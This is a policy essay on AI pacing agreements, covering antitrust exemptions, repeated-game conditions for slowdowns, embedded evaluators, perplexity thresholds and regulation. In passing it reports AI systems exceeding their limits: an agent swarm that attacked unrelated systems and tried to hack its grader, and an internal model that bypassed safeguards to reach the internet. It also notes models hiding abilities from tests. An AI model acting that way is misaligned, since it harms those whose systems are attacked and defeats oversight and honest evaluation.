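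- **Extend the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions tied to a specific danger if they were transparent, temporary and open to review.
- **Copy the law on cyber threats.** Since 2015, companies have been able to share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Congress could add AI risks to that law or write a similar one. The existing law is a shaky foundation, because political objections have held up its long-term renewal, according to the news site ArcaMax.
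- **Issue new guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They could restore them and add AI safety research.
- **Ask first.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review", in which the department states how it sees the plan under antitrust law.

Asking competition authorities first needs no new legislation, and it would also test how much the companies want to cooperate. A developer that blames the law for its inaction is less convincing if it has never submitted a plan.

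### The bill to exempt safety cooperation

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, chose an exemption modelled on the cyber-threat law. They introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, five days before employees of the AI companies published their statement on pacing. The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation:

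1. Companies could share information or assistance, including staff, data and hardware, to deal with a serious AI security risk.
2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first told the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction would go.

The listed risks include theft by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. A company would have the burden of proving that it acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. Anyone who received shared information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

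The sponsors presented the bill mainly as protection against Chinese companies that distil American models. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google and several safety groups among its supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The announcement puts much less emphasis on the second kind of cooperation, though allowing it would change the law more, because it would make a joint pause possible even without a foreign threat.

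In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar but in some ways stricter exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General, and either could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Attorney General to go to court to remove the protection.

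The July bill also does not meet Felstead's conditions for a restriction on output. It sets no time limit on a delay, requires notice but not approval, and would keep the notices from the public. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing markets covers information sharing but not agreements to delay. The rule about purpose would still make it hard to defend a price agreement as a safety measure.

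The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any cooperation likely to increase the overall risk. A pause by three careful developers, for example, might increase it if a careless fourth went ahead. This safeguard is unusual in antitrust law because it requires courts to make a judgement about AI safety, a subject with which they have little experience.

The exemption may also protect companies less than it appears to. A delay can save a developer money and spare it from cutting the price of its older models. Suppose a six-month pause saved each of three companies $1 billion. A customer could sue and argue that the saving was part of the pause's purpose, and the companies would have to prove that it was only a side effect. A US law also couldn't protect them from competition authorities elsewhere.

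The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, Claims Journal still described the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

### When safety is cover for a cartel

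Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

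Ferguson is right that an agreement among leading developers to slow down and regulation that newcomers can't afford to follow are more worrying together than separately. If the leading developers agreed to slow down but anyone could enter the market, a newcomer could overtake them and take their customers. The regulation would remove that threat. But a sincere developer would want the same combination, since a pause achieves little if a careless newcomer can ignore it. We therefore can't infer a developer's motive from the fact that it asks for both.

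Companies have used safety as an excuse to shut out competitors before. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep a plastic competitor out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them. Frontier developers could write a standard that only their own models met. Ehsan worries that two dominant companies testing each other's models could certify each other and make it harder for others to enter the market, without making AI much safer.

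Most of the antitrust experts on a panel organised by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already proved that they lack the right incentives, and preferred direct regulation of AI. A third objected to letting enforcers trade competition for safety at all, because other industries would then ask for the same treatment for their own social goals. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

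Agencies can change guidance quickly as the technology changes. But guidance doesn't bind courts or stop customers from suing, so it probably wouldn't be enough for a joint pause. It suits testing and the exchange of warnings, which are already mostly lawful.

Cooperation can also reduce safety directly. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for using technical meetings with Daimler to limit competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by using it. AI developers that met to set a common standard could likewise agree to limit their precautions, and recruits or customers who cared about safety would then have no safer company to choose. An agreement that only sets a minimum avoids this danger, as long as no developer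 promises not to exceed it.

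## Agreements to slow down, and what would make them hold

An agreement to slow down is harder to keep than an agreement to test each other's models, because each developer gains by racing while the others hold back. Developers that choose only once whether to slow down cannot respond to cheating, but those that choose repeatedly can answer it by racing too, and that threat may keep everyone careful.

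### How the threat of retaliation works

Suppose two developers each decide every month whether to be careful or to race. Each gets *R* if both are careful and *P* if both race, and a developer that races alone gets *T*. A payoff next month is worth δ times the same payoff this month, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each developer is careful until it notices that the other has raced, which takes *k* months, and then races for good.

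1. A developer that keeps the agreement gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A developer that cheats gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ]/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the earlier example, two labs could each be careful or fast, and they faced a prisoner's dilemma when the stake in winning was 2. There *T* was 2.08, *R* was 1.80 and *P* was 1.20, so the right-hand side is 0.28/0.88, or about 0.32.

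| Months before a rival notices cheating, *k* | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.83 |

If cheating is discovered within a month, even very impatient labs can keep the agreement. The formula leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe would end the game for both labs. Including that possibility lowers the first figure to about 0.28, because a lab that races also risks its own future payoffs.

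Retaliation in this example raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent, so a lab might hope that its rival will forgive cheating, and then the threat of retaliation won't deter it. If the punishment is permanent racing, a single false alarm also ends the agreement. When each careful lab has a 5 per cent chance each month of looking like a cheat, the agreement will last only about 10 months on average. Milder punishment can work if the labs are patient enough. If cheating comes to light after a month and δ is above 0.47, one month of racing is enough to deter it, and the labs can then go back to being careful.

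### A race that may end soon

The value of δ depends on the developers' patience and on the chance that the race will last another month, leaving time to retaliate. A developer that expects to win before anyone notices its cheating has no reason to fear punishment. The next table assumes that the developers are otherwise perfectly patient and that the race has a fixed chance of ending each month.

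| Chance that the race ends in a given month | Longest time that cheating can go unnoticed before the agreement fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 22 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 5 months |
| 50% | 1 month |

If both labs knew which month the race would end, the agreement would fail from the start. Nobody could punish cheating in the final month, so both labs would cheat then. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the month before, and so on back to the first month.

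Many supporters of a slowdown want it because they think AI may soon automate AI research. But if they are right, the race may also be decided soon, which would make an agreement harder to keep.

With more parties, each developer must meet the condition, so the least patient one determines whether the agreement holds. Cheaters are also harder to identify, and retaliation hurts the developers that kept their word.

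Outsiders cause a different problem, because they can catch up while the others are careful. Suppose this lowers each careful lab's payoff by 0.2 a month, and that the outsider gains no ground if either lab races. If cheating is noticed after one month, δ must then be at least 0.55 instead of 0.32. If the loss is 0.4 a month, δ must be at least 0.77. If it is 0.6 or more, the agreement is worth no more to the labs than racing, and it won't hold however good the monitoring is.

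### What the companies had done by December 2026

The companies took several steps in the autumn of 2026, and none amounts to an enforceable agreement.

| Date | Step | What is binding | What outsiders can check | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | A public promise | What the evaluators are free to report | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
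| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models | Nothing | Very little | An unknown amount of lead time |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A "morally binding" pledge | What auditors publish | Small |
| 9 November | Ten companies and six countries sign the Paris Call | Nothing | Incidents that the signers report | Small |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes a measure of its models' progress | Nothing, but it can't be undone | The figures, though not how OpenAI got them | Rivals learn where OpenAI stands |
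| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | A public statement | Little, except through evaluators | Up to six weeks of lead time, perhaps more |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before new models help to build later ones | An experiment it can end | Little, except through evaluators | Up to two weeks for each model |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence | Nothing until others agree | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

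The first of these steps was part of a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Hardly anyone suffered, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

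He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
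2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first. This fits the theory, since a developer can open itself to outside scrutiny alone at little risk but falls behind if it slows down alone. Other chief executives have also called for a slower pace, as Huamani and Chan noted, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. Altman's and Musk's companies have provided better evidence. OpenAI and Musk's xAI both signed the White House accord that month, and OpenAI later published its own figures and proposals.

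### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators matter to an agreement mainly because they could catch cheating sooner. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. He names METR as an example and compares such evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

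Evaluators won't notice everything. Suppose that they have a chance *q* of discovering cheating in any given month, after which the rival races for good. The agreement then holds if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)].

| Chance of discovering cheating each month, *q* | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.82 |

Raising the chance of discovery, *q*, from 10 to 50 per cent helps much more than raising it from 50 per cent to certainty, so evaluators can be useful without being perfect. But they must be free to report what they find. If an evaluator discovers a secret training run but has signed a contract not to mention it, *q* is still zero for the rivals.

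Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but they can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. A joint slowdown would need evaluators at all the main developers, which Amodei has asked governments to require. Karpf objects that evaluators will go easy on companies they may later want to work for. This matters most in a slowdown agreement, because overlooking a breach does more harm than overlooking a weak safety test: it lets one company overtake its rivals while they hold back.

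### Delays that the companies chose themselves

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI had a problem to fix whatever its rivals did, so the delay is weak evidence that it would slow down because of an agreement.

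Altman also said in September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before its models began hacking outside systems. The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from the stock market, but private investors also want a return.

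Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

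Outsiders can see that Anthropic announced a delay, but they can't easily tell what it gave up. A reader of that post, Archimedes, asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its chips to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would expose such a trick. A third, Afterimage, thought that Anthropic wouldn't throw away people's trust for a very minor gain unless superintelligence was only a few months off. This is the logic of the repeated game, and its weakness is that concern for reputation restrains a developer only while it expects to need a good one.

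Even a genuine delay in pretraining may slow progress very little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. He found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and running experiments during the delay, so the next model starts later but from a better position.

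Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other measure. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. The aim is to keep humans involved in recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

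| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The delays can add up to more than one waiting period because the wait applies again to each new model. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. The rule Amodei describes would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count.

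A 14-day wait is a small enough burden for a company to try alone, and a trial would show whether the rule works in practice. But outsiders cannot see which model Anthropic's researchers are using at any given time, so its rivals would have to rely on the embedded evaluators, who could check the company's internal records.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Developers can't agree to stop at a certain level of capability unless they can measure it the same way. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

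Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this score. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

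overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures that OpenAI released. The last column below converts them into the average probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms per token, as most developers do.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
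| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Small differences in the score therefore correspond to very large differences in what a model can do. A limit on perplexity would have to be precise, which is difficult when companies build their models differently. Andrew O'Shei objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens, the size of its vocabulary and the test text. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. If the logarithms add up to −900 for both, they score 0.90 and 0.75. This difference comes entirely from how they divide the text, yet it is about as large as the difference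 between GPT-4 and the model that made mathematical breakthroughs.

Developers could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and by using the same test text. Someone independent would have to keep that text secret, or a company could train on it to make its model look more advanced. Under a limit, the company would instead be tempted to make its model look worse.

A harder problem is that perplexity misses part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. A company at the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and put its compute into longer reasoning or later stages of training. O'Shei adds that perplexity can't predict what an agent will do with access to real systems, and he would rather test that directly in isolated environments. His objection is strongest against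 using perplexity to measure danger, but OpenAI's idea, as he describes it, is to use it to decide when a developer must stop and pass safety and control tests, which doesn't require the score to measure danger.

Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research than block a model until its safeguards catch up with its capabilities. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

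| What the agreement limits | How rivals could check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI research | By counting chips and electricity, though not easily what they are used for | More efficient methods |
| Perplexity | By testing the model on a common text | Longer reasoning and later stages of training |
| Dangerous abilities, unless safeguards match them | By testing the model and judging the results | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the model hides |

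Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but that shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI can't take the information back, so publishing it is a more convincing signal than a statement of principle. The signal is still imperfect, because a company that is doing well may also want its rivals, recruits and investors to know.

OpenAI's proposal on 30 November built on this measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits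 on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose that control, and that they call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a fixed limit would make little sense if safety research succeeded. But an agreement needs a rule for deciding when to raise the limit. If each company judges its own confidence, the most confident one will raise the limit for everyone, just as the most optimistic lab decides for the group when any lab can act alone.

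### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they use, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

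Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave one of the clearest accounts of how this should work, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Companies would have internal controls to detect problems and would review their own risks. Outside auditors would then examine them, and each board would read the auditors' reports independently of management. These measures cover how companies check their AI, not how fast they develop it, so a company could keep its word without slowing down.

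Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In a repeated game, rivals can't tell whether a company has cheated if it wrote its own rules. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text leaves room for later laws.

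Its main value may be that xAI and Meta signed it. An agreement on pacing would need both companies, and they have now accepted outside auditors in principle. If the auditors turn out to be thorough, the companies would have part of what they need to verify a slowdown before they agree to one.

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. Shared alerts could still help, since a developer that learns of a rival's accident may revise its estimate of the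 danger.

### What a law could add

A law can make developers careful even if they are impatient or the race is about to end, because it changes what they gain by racing. In the two-lab example, a lab gains 0.28 by racing against a careful rival, so an expected penalty above 0.28 removes the incentive. The fewer violations the government catches, the larger the fine has to be. If it catches half of them, the fine has to be above 0.56. If it catches only a tenth, the fine has to be above 2.8, nearly as much as the 3 that a safe win is worth to the winner.

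Existing US penalties are far smaller than that. New York's law on frontier developers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size may be enough to make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, as the law requires, but it wouldn't enforce a slowdown.

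The companies' own proposals have become stricter. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for laws that would make frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, in the week that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, recounts. By November Amodei was proposing laws with five elements:

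- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer
- a waiting period before new models can help to build their successors
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

He would also let the government block the release of a model, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Blocking a model is a far stronger sanction than a fine, because it takes away what the company hoped to gain by racing. But somebody has to judge the risk, and Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so poor, but he would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

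A law would also commit a company in a way it can't easily commit itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm can gain by irrevocably committing to caution. But a company can quickly reverse its own policy, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company can't repeal a law, though it can lobby for repeal.

### Relief from a race or protection from smaller rivals

Companies that ask for regulation may want relief from a race that none of them can leave on its own. They may also want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If complying with a law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but only about 0.03 per cent for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Such a fixed cost helps large companies even if the law makes AI safer.

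Several proposals try to spare startups the burden of compliance by covering only companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The legal publication Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds help them. A large customer or partner may insist that a startup meet the same standards anyway. An exemption also reduces safety, since a small company that is careless with a capable model would escape the rules.

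The details of what a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than the request itself:

| If the company mainly wants relief from the race | If it mainly wants protection |
|---|---|
| Rules that apply to the most advanced models | Rules that apply to every developer |
| Strict checks on itself and its closest rivals | Paperwork that large companies can easily afford |
| Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement once newcomers are out |
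| Freedom for states to go further | One federal law that overrides stricter state laws |
| Continued liability for harm | Immunity for companies that comply |

Amodei's November proposals mostly fit the left-hand column. A waiting period would bind the companies with the best models, and a smaller rival could use the time to catch up. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he also says that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. These proposals seem poorly suited to protecting Anthropic from startups. It is less clear that he is giving up an advantage over OpenAI and Google, because a rule that slowed all three companies equally would leave Anthropic in front.

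OpenAI's November proposal is harder to classify because so much depends on where the thresholds are set and who measures them. A company can also have both motives at once. Lawmakers don't need to decide which is stronger, as long as they write rules that would make sense even if the companies were acting purely out of self-interest.

### Developers outside the agreement

Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. A purely American slowdown could gain no more time than the US lead over Chinese models before Chinese developers caught up, and he puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is 12 months and US developers work at half their usual speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead disappears after 24 months. The US companies make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they have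 gained 12 months. If they slowed down less, the lead would last longer, but they would still gain 12 months in the end.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is at least as long as the largest lead he mentions. The lead may be smaller for publicly available models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December, though the leading US companies have stronger unreleased models.

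Slowing Chinese developers too would make the lead last longer. If US companies worked at half speed and export controls on chips held Chinese developers to 80 per cent of their usual speed, the same 12-month lead would last 40 months and gain the US companies 20 months. Amodei supports keeping the controls and, Mowshowitz notes, backs three bills to tighten them. Even without controls, Chinese developers may slow somewhat when US companies do, because some of them train on American models' answers. However, cutting a government off from chips may make it less willing to negotiate about safety.

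Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any plausible lead could provide, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but only as fast as the US needed to avoid losing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepts that it may make sense to start with domestic regulation.

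The conditions for a lasting agreement between companies also apply to governments. Each government would need to notice cheating before it became decisive, and neither could appeal to a higher authority to punish it. China and the United States have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help prevent a false alarm from ending an agreement, but it relies on each side to report its own accidents. To detect a secret training run, the two governments would need inspectors or a way to monitor large data centres, and each would have to let the other look at technology it considers vital to its security.
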